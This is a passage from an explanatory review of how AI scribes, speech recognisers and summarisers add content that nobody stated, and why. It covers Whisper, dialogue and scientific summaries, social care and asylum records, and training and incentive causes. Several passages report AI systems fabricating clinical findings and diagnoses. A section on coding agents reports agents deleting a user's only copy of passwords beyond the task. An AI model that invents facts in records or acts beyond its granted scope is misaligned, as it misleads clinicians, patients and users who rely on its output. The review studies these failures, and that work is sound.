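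- The full instructions to reviewers, including whether a reasonable inference counts as an error and how serious an error must be. One vendor advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.
- Who reviewed the notes, and whether they searched for errors themselves or checked a list of flags.
- The kinds of error they looked for, with additions separate from omissions, and unrequested diagnoses separate from invented facts.
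- For automated reviewers, both the share of real errors they catch and the share of sound notes they wrongly flag. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends reporting these together, because overall agreement can mislead. If five notes in 100 are unsafe, a reviewer that passes every note will agree with the clinicians 95% of the time and miss all five.
- The product's version or test date, whether it had access to patient records, and what kinds of consultation it heard.
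- The sample size and margin of error. The 27.8% from the 115 re-reviewed notes has a 95% confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products that are ten points apart.

A hospital choosing between two scribes could avoid most of these problems by giving both the same consultations and having the same reviewers apply the same rule. The model fees for *One note in three* were about $530 for all 565 notes, although recording and processing the consultations took much longer than the review. Because Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking when the instruction changed, the hospital could also count errors under both a strict rule and a lenient one before deciding which product is better.

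## Do speech recognisers and summarisers outside medicine add content too?

Speech recognisers and general summarisers also add content, even though they have no Assessment heading to fill. Recognisers sometimes fill pauses with sentences nobody said, and summarisers present as fact what people only implied.

### Sentences nobody spoke

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The team cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023.

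Whisper tended to invent different words each time it transcribed the same audio. The researchers therefore looked for segments where two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said, then checked those by hand. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts got this nearly right and then added different recipes, one with softened butter and the other with an egg wash.

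The manual check confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because the method missed any segment where Whisper invented the same words twice.

Across the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, and the researchers considered 38% of them harmful. Some described violence, and others (13%) contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions. When one speaker recalled their wife booking a doctor's appointment, Whisper added "you got quite a handicap". Another 8% implied a false authority, often with phrases from online videos, such as "Thank you for watching!"

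Pauses seem to partly explain the invented text. Segments with invented text had no detectable speech for 29% of their length on average, compared with 26% for the rest. The difference is small, but it remained when the researchers allowed for the speaker's age, education and other characteristics. People with aphasia paused far more than the other speakers, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of their segments, compared with 1.2% of the other speakers' segments. Consultations have silences too, for instance while a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

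Whisper had improved by December 2023, when the team ran the 187 segments again and only 12 still produced invented text. Chance cannot explain the drop, since about five in six of the earlier transcripts of those segments had contained some. The team also tested the segments on recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The test could not establish that, because the team had chosen the segments for Whisper's failures on them, and other recognisers might fail on different audio.

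### Newer speech recognisers

Other recognisers also add content. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of companies' earnings calls. The researchers selected segments on which the models disagreed most and paid annotators to mark any words that matched no sound in the recording. Depending on the model, between 21.4% and 43.8% of the 3,611 segments in the final set contained invented text.

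The team deliberately chose hard audio and warns that these are not rates for ordinary use. But the rates do imply a minimum for the full collection of 57,390 segments. Even if the models invented nothing in the segments that nobody checked, they added or wrongly repeated text in 1.3% to 2.6% of the collection, which is close to what Koenecke and colleagues found for Whisper in 2023.

Much of the invented text was trivial. On average, a recogniser's ten most common invented phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its inventions. But a language model rated more than a quarter of the inventions as seriously distorting the meaning, even for the three recognisers whose errors were mostly minor.

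Speech recognisers built around large language models also add content. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) evaluates two of them, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, and reports hallucinations in 142 (7.3%) of 1,950 outputs checked by hand. The outputs came from English and German recordings of the European Parliament.

Some researchers test recognisers on audio that contains no speech at all. This removes any argument about what counts as an addition, because the correct transcript is empty. The results still vary widely:

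| Source of the figure | Recogniser | Recordings without speech that produced text |
|---|---|---|
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), citing a 2025 study | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% |
| Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% |
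| *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) | Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR | 25.2% each |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | FunASR | 29.3% |

The first two rows concern the same version of Whisper, so their results must differ because of the sounds or settings used. The last two rows come from researchers who were promoting their own recogniser, which wrote text for only 4.5% of the files, and who assembled the test set themselves. None of these figures predicts how often a finished product invents a sentence, because real recordings are mostly speech and developers can remove silent stretches before transcription.

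### "Their son Johnny"

Summarisers can add content more easily than speech recognisers because they do not have to keep to the speakers' words. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examines how models summarise everyday conversations. In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late. Betsy asks "What about Johnny?", and they argue about who will fetch him from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called him "their son Johnny". He probably is their son, but neither of them said so, and he could be a nephew or a stepson.

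The paper calls this circumstantial inference, meaning a statement that the conversation suggests but gives no direct evidence for. To explain why conversations invite such statements, it draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Two parents talking about their son Johnny have no reason to tell each other that he is their son. A summariser writing for an outsider has to guess the relationship or leave it vague.

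Two linguists marked unsupported or distorted passages in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller language model, and one of them sorted the errors by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error. Circumstantial inference, meaning a plausible guess that the source doesn't directly support, made up roughly 38% of the two models' errors but only 1% of the errors by BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise. More than half of BART's errors were mistakes of logic, such as putting events in the wrong order. GPT-4 made fewer errors than BART, but a reader would find a plausible guess harder to spot than events in the wrong order.

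The 38% figure depends on one person's judgement of what a conversation implies, and both language models are now old. Two of the three authors worked for Abridge, the scribe vendor whose guidelines allow some inferences in clinical notes. But while the paper accepts that a guess about family relationships may be reasonable in a chat, it warns that inferring diabetes from a doctor and patient's talk about blood sugar has more serious consequences.

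### Which additions do readers mind?

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, built the disagreement over inference into their labels. Annotators marked each suspected hallucination in a summary as one of the following:

- Unwanted: the passage contradicts it, or it has no support in the passage or in general knowledge.
- Benign: it is clearly not in the passage, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it.
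- Questionable: people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

The correct election year in the summary of the Zac Goldsmith article would be benign. "Chest clear" in the invented telephone note would be unwanted, since nothing in the call or in general knowledge supports it. "Suspected type 2 diabetes" could be benign or questionable, depending on whether the reader thinks the symptoms are enough to support it.

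Ten models each summarised the same passages. The team kept passages for which automatic detectors disagreed about many of the summaries, so the rates are far higher than in normal use. The label a reader chooses as the threshold changes them a good deal:

| Model | Unwanted only | Adding questionable | Adding benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
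| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |

GPT-4o did best when only unwanted additions were counted, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when all additions were. Counting all additions also moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth place to joint seventh, because about a fifth of its summaries contained benign additions but nothing worse. Someone summarising for a general reader might welcome benign additions, but someone preparing evidence for a court would not.

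The annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, found the middle categories hard to apply. When they worked independently, annotators in some groups agreed no more often than chance. Agreement rose after they discussed their differences, but it was still noticeably lower when they had to separate questionable cases from the rest.

### Leaderboards

FaithBench grew out of a public leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a company's documents. For the leaderboard, language models summarise a fixed set of texts, and Vectara's own detection software estimates how many summaries contain unsupported information.

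Rates on the original leaderboard were low. In 2025, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported 1.4% for GPT-5, 2.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% for Grok 4. Vectara then introduced a harder set of documents. On that set, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 10.6% in March 2026, according to the blog post *The Hallucination Showdown* (Intelligibberish, 2026). Because the documents changed, the higher rates don't mean that models became less faithful.

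Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that summaries need checking. It also keeps the new documents private, which stops developers from training their models on them but prevents outsiders from checking the scores. One version of its scoring software, HHEM-2.1, had a balanced accuracy of 56% on the hard cases in FaithBench, where guessing would give 50%. It should do better on ordinary summaries, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two models is too small to mean anything. Buyers also cannot tell from a single rate whether a model adds harmless background or invents facts.

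### Summaries that claim more than the research

A summariser can also go beyond its source by making a finding sound more general or more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes:

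| Change | Original finding | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a particular group to a general claim | Patients in a trial had more blood clots on aspirin than on enoxaparin after a hip or knee replacement | Enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" after these operations |
| From past to present tense | Drinking coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats | Drinking coffee does not significantly increase them |
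| From a finding to a recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet in patients with heart disease | The diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach", particularly for men |

Across all the models, summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing a broad conclusion of this kind as the abstracts themselves. The team also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by three GPT-4 and DeepSeek models with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of the rates, so the models did not necessarily produce five times as many broad summaries. The experts were also writing for other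 doctors, and university press officers might have drawn broad conclusions more often than they did.

In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, but this usually backfired. The next table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion, and gives the number of additional summaries that had one.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
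|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The result covers only one wording of the instruction to be faithful, so other wordings might work, but each would need testing.

The standard in this study is strict. Many readers would accept the change of tense in the coffee example, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They argue that justification does not matter when the user has asked only for a summary, because a faithful summary should keep the scope that the researchers chose. The standard is close to the stricter rule for clinical notes.

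Added recommendations, the nearest equivalent to a scribe's unrequested advice, were rare. With the simple request, each of the four older models turned a finding into a recommendation in three to six of 200 summaries (1.5% to 3%). They removed a recommendation from the original slightly more often, in four to ten summaries each. By contrast, three of the four were much more likely to broaden a claim about a particular group than to narrow one.

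*Generics in science communication* (2026), the closest follow-up on a newer model, found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including broad ones without words like "many" or "some", more highly than members of the public and experts did. When asked how scientists should report results, ChatGPT-5 preferred these broad statements, while people clearly disliked them. This suggests that the tendency persists, but the study tested how models judge statements, not how they summarise.

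### Research reports by 2026 models

Better evidence on current models comes from systems that search for documents and write a report on them. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured how often such reports draw firmer or broader conclusions than their sources justify, which they call smoothing. For example, a report might say that one technique is more promising than another when the cited documents show this only under certain conditions.

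To score a report, language models first extracted its main conclusions. One model then searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially misleading.

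Every system had a problem on all four sets of questions. For OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6, 23% to 32% of conclusions scored at least 3, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models had been the most cautious in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so a model family's faithfulness on one task may not carry over to a different task or a later version.

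These rates are not comparable with those for single-document summaries. Users of a research system want it to draw conclusions, so a conclusion counts as added content only in being stated more strongly than the evidence justifies. A model that searches every cited document for objections will also find more than most readers would, much as a lenient review of scribes' notes upheld far more errors than a strict one. Still, Gemini's rate is high enough that a stricter panel would probably find a serious problem too.

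### Records about people in care

Social workers use AI tools to turn recorded conversations into case notes, assessments and other official documents. For a study published in February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers in England and Scotland who had used the tools. Oliver Bruff, one of its researchers, described the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar for people who work in children's services.

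Several interviewees had found fabricated text in their drafts. In the most serious case, the draft said that someone had symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had discussed in the conversation. The social worker noticed this while checking the draft and removed it before the record went into the council's system. Other drafts named the wrong people. Some covered the weather or a family's pets when the important matter was that a child's parents were having distressing arguments. Those details may have come up in the conversation, in which case they were irrelevant but not invented.

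The interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. Councils have mostly evaluated the tools by how much time they save, and Bruff said less well-funded councils could not afford a broader assessment even if they wanted one. The known cases are only those somebody noticed. Some social workers compared a draft with their memory line by line, while others spent about two minutes looking for glaring mistakes. None said errors had got through in their own work, but some believed they had seen errors in colleagues' records.

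At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average and that records had become more detailed and accurate. Morgan compared the tool to "a Dictaphone and a typist". The comparison is fair as far as saving time goes, but a typist who could not make out a passage would normally leave a gap or ask, and would not add a mental health symptom.

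Invented details in these records can affect decisions about where a child lives. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that social workers' use of the tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents" and posed significant risks to family justice. A judge reading a report months later cannot tell whether a sentence came from the family or the software.

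AI summaries of asylum interviews raise a similar concern. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Britain's interior ministry checked 203 summaries and 45 (22%) failed. A summary can fail because it omits something important, so 22% is not the rate of additions. More worryingly, applicants may correct the transcript of their interview but may not see the summary that the decision maker reads, even though they would be the people most likely to notice an invented detail.

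### How do these additions compare with those in clinical notes?

Most kinds of addition in clinical notes have a counterpart elsewhere:

| Kind of addition | Outside medicine | In a clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| Text where nothing was audible | "Thank you for watching!" during an interview | An aspirin allergy after the patient's inaudible answer |
| A plausible fact that nobody stated | "Their son Johnny" | "Suspected type 2 diabetes" |
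| More certainty than the source | One trial's result as a general claim | "Peptic ulcer disease" before the tests |
| Advice that nobody gave | A diet that "should be considered" | "Advice: continue chemotherapy" |
| A serious fabrication | Suicidal ideation in a care record | Examination findings after a telephone call |

GPT-4 added a relationship that was not stated in a chat about who will collect Johnny, although the chat had no heading for an assessment. The SOAP template therefore cannot be the only reason scribes add content, though it may well encourage diagnoses.

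Clinical additions are often harder to recognise. A reader knows at once that "Thank you for watching!" does not belong in an interview, but a doctor expects to find "Chest clear" in a note. Clinical additions can also be harder to check, because the recording behind a signed note may be gone, whereas readers can compare a summary of a published paper with the paper itself.

A scribe can also combine both kinds of failure. If its speech recogniser invents a sentence during a pause, the language model may copy that sentence into the note. A reviewer who has only the transcript will find the sentence there and accept it, so someone has to listen to the recording to discover that nobody said it.

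## Why do the systems add content nobody asked for?

These additions have five plausible causes. Training examples may contain facts that their sources lack. A model may add words that usually follow others in medical text, even when they don't apply to the patient. Templates have headings to fill, training may reward fuller answers, and suppliers may profit from notes that list more diagnoses. Several of these causes can contribute to the same sentence. Researchers have tested the first by changing the training examples and counting the difference in additions, but much of the case for the other four is inference.

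### Training notes that contain more than the recording

Developers can adapt a general language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on sources paired with finished texts. For a scribe, each pair might be a consultation transcript and the note the doctor wrote afterwards. Training adjusts the model so that each word of the doctor's note becomes more probable given the transcript.

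Suppose a doctor listens to a coughing patient's chest without commenting, then writes "Chest clear". The note is accurate, but nothing in the transcript supports those words. Training a model on this transcript and note still makes the words more probable, and it can only do so by linking them to something the transcript does contain, such as the cough. After enough similar pairs, the model may write "Chest clear" for any patient with a cough, even one who phoned in and whose chest nobody listened to.

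News summarisers had the same problem. The BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied were the opening sentences of the articles, which often give names and dates that the rest of the article does not repeat. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a survey, reports that 76.9% of these reference summaries contained something unfaithful to the article, and lists such mismatches among the main reasons for extrinsic hallucinations.

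*Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) varied the share of news articles in the training data whose summaries named people, places or other entities missing from the article. As that share rose, the model produced fewer factually correct entities. But its score for word overlap with the journalists' summaries seemed to improve, so a developer who relied on that score would have preferred the less accurate model.

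*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest medical test. It used discharge summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for their patients, and treated one section of the hospital record as the source. In 100 summaries, two senior medical students found 286 statements that were unsupported by that section or contradicted it. Most were probably not the doctors' mistakes, because the doctors could also draw on the rest of the record and on things nobody had written down.

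The researchers removed or replaced those statements by hand. They then fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, one on the 100 original summaries and the other on the cleaned versions. Each copy summarised the hospital stays of 20 other patients. The copy trained on the originals averaged 2.60 unsupported or contradictory statements per summary, close to the 2.86 in its training examples, while the copy trained on the cleaned versions averaged 1.55. The two copies left out about the same number of key facts, so the improvement did not come from writing less.

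One summary from the first copy included an instruction to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day. That dose was not in the source, and a patient might well have followed the instruction.

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) returned to the same task with a newer model, Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning the model on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled its errors, from 29 to 57. The number of medical procedures with no support in the source rose from two to eleven. Clinicians still rated the model's summaries as more fluent and coherent after fine-tuning than before it.

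Separating unsupported facts from contradictions makes the pattern clearer. The last row is for a version of Llama 3.1 that the team trained to prefer corrected summaries over its own first drafts.

| Model | Training for this task | Unsupported facts | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Doctors' summaries as written | 49 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | The same summaries, cleaned | 27 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 21 | 8 |
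| Llama 3.1 | Clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | Preference for corrected summaries | 7 | 8 |

Training greatly changed the number of unsupported facts but hardly changed the number of contradictions. We would expect this if models learn to add content from examples that contain additions. Consistent with this explanation, the earlier paper *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) reported that models trained on hospital summaries were much more faithful when researchers first rewrote the unsupported sentences in those summaries.

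The medical experiments are small, and none of them tested a commercial scribe. They also leave much of the problem unexplained, because Llama 2 still averaged 1.55 errors after training on cleaned examples. Larger models without fine-tuning for the task add content too. GPT-5 made 36 errors in Seethakantha and colleagues' test, more than the untuned Llama 3.1. Hegselmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 five example summaries in its prompt, and it averaged 0.70 errors with original examples and 0.40 with cleaned ones. It averaged 0.45 with no examples, and with only 20 patients these differences are too small to mean much. Flawed training pairs probably matter less if a supplier builds its scribe by writing instructions for a general model instead of fine-tuning one on doctors' notes.

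### The likeliest next words

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the transcript and what it has already written. Medical text often mentions diabetes, usually type 2, soon after tiredness and constant thirst, so "suspected type 2 diabetes" is a likely continuation of a note that lists those symptoms.

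Once the model has written a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes that the doctor never mentioned, it uses that diagnosis as context for the rest of the note. Dietary advice commonly follows such a diagnosis, so "Dietary advice given" becomes more probable in the Plan section.

The ulcer note in *Beyond Literal Summarization* fits this account. After listing "Peptic ulcer disease" in the Assessment, the model wrote a Plan that proposed treating any *H. pylori* infection without penicillin and considering an endoscopy (a camera examination of the stomach) if symptoms persisted. Both are sensible for a patient with a suspected ulcer and a penicillin allergy, but the doctor mentioned neither. The example doesn't prove that the diagnosis led to the Plan, because the same symptoms could have prompted both. To test that, someone would have to delete the diagnosis from the draft and have the model write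 the Plan again.

Summaries outside medicine contain similar guesses. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives examples from that model. One news story described police finding plants in "an elaborate grow house", and the summary called it a cannabis grow house. Another gave worldwide case numbers as of 14 March without naming the disease, and the summary added COVID-19. Both guesses were right, as guesses based on common patterns often are, but such guesses go wrong for unusual patients, whose doctors most need accurate notes.

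Liu and colleagues came fairly close to testing the role of common patterns by planting unsupported diagnoses in hospital records. Their main model repeated a planted diagnosis more often if it commonly accompanies the patient's main condition. This suggests that familiar combinations are more likely to be kept in a summary, but it isn't evidence that a model will invent them, because the planted diagnoses were already in the source.

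A model's reliance on its own draft might also explain why summaries tend to become less faithful towards the end. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found the lowest faithfulness near the end of summaries for nearly all the models it tested, with a steeper decline in longer summaries. Asgari and colleagues found the most major hallucinations in the Plan, which comes last in a SOAP note. But its position may not be the reason, because errors in a Plan are more likely to affect treatment.

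Some additions do not fit this explanation. For example, one scribe used "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand, as a patient's name. That is an unlikely name, so a better guess is that the scribe transcribed a word in the recording incorrectly.

### Headings with nothing to put under them

A template can lead a system to invent content by requiring a section that the consultation gave it no information to fill. If the note must have a section for physical examination and the consultation was by telephone, the accurate entry is "not examined". But the model's training data may include few notes with that entry, and its instructions may not mention the option. The model will then tend to write a list of findings, because that is what usually appears under the heading.

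The most relevant evidence is the finding in *One note in three* that scribes invented names and sexes. The paper concludes that the products fill unknowns with invented specifics instead of flagging them, but it does not count how often they did flag an unknown. We therefore don't know whether a product guesses every time or only occasionally, which would be a different fault.

Differences between the three products also suggest that format matters. Scribe A dropped diagnoses, which the researchers attribute to the format of its notes, but they found no cases where it invented an examination after a remote consultation. Scribes B and C did invent examinations, but the researchers found no dropped diagnoses in their notes. If Scribe A's templates have no compulsory headings for an examination or a diagnosis, that would explain both results. But Scribe A also worked from written transcripts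 while the others listened to audio, and the three products may use different models.

Scribe A's two templates allow a rough comparison within one product. Their overall error rates were almost identical, at 0.447 and 0.461 findings per note. However, a useful test would compare a template that requires an examination section with one that lets the model leave it out.

Researchers have started to instruct models that they can leave a section blank. In *When Reasoning Hurts*, Faisal (2026) told models writing SOAP notes to put "No information provided" in any section the conversation did not support, and not to add normal examination findings. All the models received this instruction throughout, so the study cannot show what difference it made.

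*JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes an entry in a note-writing competition that searched the conversation separately for each part of the SOAP note. According to the paper, this probably tied the notes more closely to the source. The system beat the competition's baseline, but possibly for other reasons.

### Rewards for a fuller answer

After a model's initial training, developers usually train it on preferences. People, or another language model, compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The developers then adjust the model to produce more responses like those chosen.

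A rater might compare two drafts of the invented note, one that leaves the Assessment blank and one that suggests diabetes and sets out a sensible plan. The second looks more useful, especially to a rater who does not check it against the call. If raters often choose such drafts, the model will learn to supply a diagnosis.

There is good evidence that preference training makes responses longer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper about writing style, cites research that attributes much of the measured improvement from this training to length. It also notes that raters favour lists, bold text and responses that match the user's views. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) remarks, without measuring it, that people tend to rate thorough answers above brief, vague ones, including in summarisation.

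Longer summaries can be more faithful than shorter ones. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, GPT-4 without examples wrote the longest summaries, averaging 165 words and 0.45 errors each, while Llama 2 trained on the original summaries averaged 98 words and 2.60 errors. Preference training can also reduce additions if the more faithful text is preferred. When Seethakantha and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to prefer corrected summaries, its unsupported facts fell from 21 to 7. That experiment shows that preferences can change how much a model adds, but not that the preferences used to train commercial models have made them add more.

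Models often give help that nobody requested. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tested chatbots with inputs too vague to answer properly, and many produced long, generic advice instead of asking what the user wanted. The paper interprets this as a tendency to offer help rather than a lack of knowledge, but it did not test that explanation by changing the models' training. Newer models were slightly wordier, though the correlation across 57 models was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in wordiness.

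Researchers can count unrequested actions directly in experiments on coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent should delete two junk files, but some agents also deleted the only copy of a set of passwords.

The researchers ran paired versions of their scenarios that differed only in whether the request stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent Claude Code never overstepped when the request included this statement, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it was missing. For the underlying models that the team compared across products, removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

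Adding a line to a note is very different from deleting a file, but the limits of a scribe's task are similarly unclear. For example, a request to "write up this consultation" does not settle whether the model should supply a diagnosis. The experiment shows that unclear limits lead to more unrequested actions. It does not establish whether preference training is why the agents tend to do too much rather than too little.

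People also do more than they were asked to do. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured how much of each code change was necessary and compared 18 models with human developers. Ten models made significantly fewer unneeded changes than the developers, while three models from Google's Gemini Flash family made more. On one set of tasks, the models that solved more problems also tended to make more unneeded changes. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training gives every model a general tendency to do too much.

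### Do reasoning models add more?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For the invented call, those steps might lead from thirst to diabetes to diet, and the model might then include both conclusions in the note. Or it might use the steps to check its draft against the transcript. The best tests of which happens change the amount of reasoning and keep the model the same.

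| Study | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Gave DeepSeek-V3 the reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 had written | V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3% |
| Vectara | Told V3 to think step by step | V3's rate fell from 3.9% to 1.5% |
| Yuan and Zhang | Increased GPT-5's reasoning | Faithfulness scores fell on all three sets of documents |
| Yuan and Zhang | Increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning | Mixed results |
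| Faisal | Switched on GPT-5.4's reasoning for SOAP notes | Quality fell by 0.8 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale |
| Faisal | Did the same for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B | Little change |

Vectara ran its tests because R1, the reasoning model, hallucinated in 14.3% of summaries, far more than V3. V3 did slightly better when given R1's reasoning text, so the text was probably not the cause. Five human annotators then reviewed 50 pairs of summaries in which Vectara's detector had flagged only one model's summary. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and judged 33 of those benign, meaning that general knowledge supported the addition. Vectara describes R1 as "overhelping" and suspects that its training is the cause, but did not test this.

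Yuan and Zhang's *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) makes it harder to blame reasoning in general for added content. GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness scores of all the systems they tested, and human readers rated it the most faithful of the five they compared. But its scores fell as the researchers increased its reasoning. Yuan and Zhang suggest that a model can "over-think" a source and start to fill gaps that don't exist.

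The results for Gemini depend on the measure. When it used the most reasoning on scientific articles, its score was at its lowest on one automatic measure of faithfulness and at its highest on another. At least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to faithfulness on these articles, so a small change in either score does not mean much.

Faisal's study, which involved writing up 326 conversations, is the closest to a scribe's work. GPT-5.4's notes received lower ratings with reasoning switched on, both from two LLM judges and on a set of automatic measures. But the ratings combined accuracy with completeness, so they do not show that GPT-5.4 added more. The notes may have become worse by leaving things out.

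Reasoning looks worse when different models are compared. On Vectara's harder leaderboard, models are instructed to use only the passage and not to infer. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all had hallucination rates above 10%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a rate of 3.3%. But these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also reports disagreement among researchers about whether this still holds after a full course of training. For a scribe, it makes sense to test the exact model and setting that doctors will use.

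### Products that gain from extra diagnoses

The supplier decides what its scribe should produce. If a practice leaves an insights feature on for everyone, a doctor who never requested a diagnosis may still find one in the Assessment section of the note.

Payment could encourage this too. In the United States, the fee for a visit depends partly on how complex the documented problems are, and some insurance plans receive more money for patients with more recorded conditions. A scribe that also suggests billing codes may therefore be worth more to a hospital if its notes contain more diagnoses. If the supplier tests several versions and keeps the one that brings customers the most revenue, it may unintentionally choose one that adds invented conditions.

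The rule against coders inferring a diagnosis offers some protection, but an AI scribe can unintentionally bypass it. If the scribe puts an inferred diagnosis in the note and the doctor signs it, the coder sees an ordinary documented diagnosis.

This argument rests on incentives, and a rise in coded diagnoses would not be enough to confirm it. Doctors discuss many conditions that they never have time to write down, so a scribe that records them accurately will also increase the count, and the higher payment may be justified. Separating the two explanations would require checking the extra diagnoses against the recordings. Suppliers also have reasons to avoid additions, since an insurer can challenge an unsupported diagnosis and doctors may abandon a scribe they have to keep correcting.

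Buyers can weaken those reasons. Under Ontario's scoring, for example, a supplier had much more to gain from having a presence in the province than from removing invented findings.

There is better evidence that product design in general affects how often a model oversteps. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in several coding products, and it overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one and 27.7% in another. Products that let the agent proceed by default had much higher rates than OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing. The researchers did not examine what the companies stood to gain, but their results are a good reason not to blame additions on the language model alone.

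### Which causes fit the invented note?

Line (b), "Suspected type 2 diabetes", fits all five causes. Doctors often write down suspicions they did not voice, the symptoms suggest diabetes, the Assessment section needs an entry, a rater might like the suggestion, and a diagnosis may increase the fee. We cannot tell from one note which of these mattered.

The system could have added line (c), "Dietary advice given", because line (b) had put diabetes in the draft and dietary advice is standard for diabetes. The line could also come from training on notes by doctors who record routine advice out of habit.

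"Chest clear" is harder to explain by the patient's symptoms, since thirst and tiredness do not point to a chest examination. Line (d) seems more likely to come from an Objective heading and from training notes in which doctors recorded examinations they had done without mentioning them aloud.

Line (e), "Blood test done", records the doctor's request as a completed test. Training examples explain this better than the template does, since "Blood test requested" would have filled the Plan equally well. If a nurse takes the blood before the doctor finishes the note, the transcript contains a request and the note correctly records a completed test. A model trained on such pairs could learn to turn requests into completed actions.

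These explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Change | Result that would support the cause |
|---|---|
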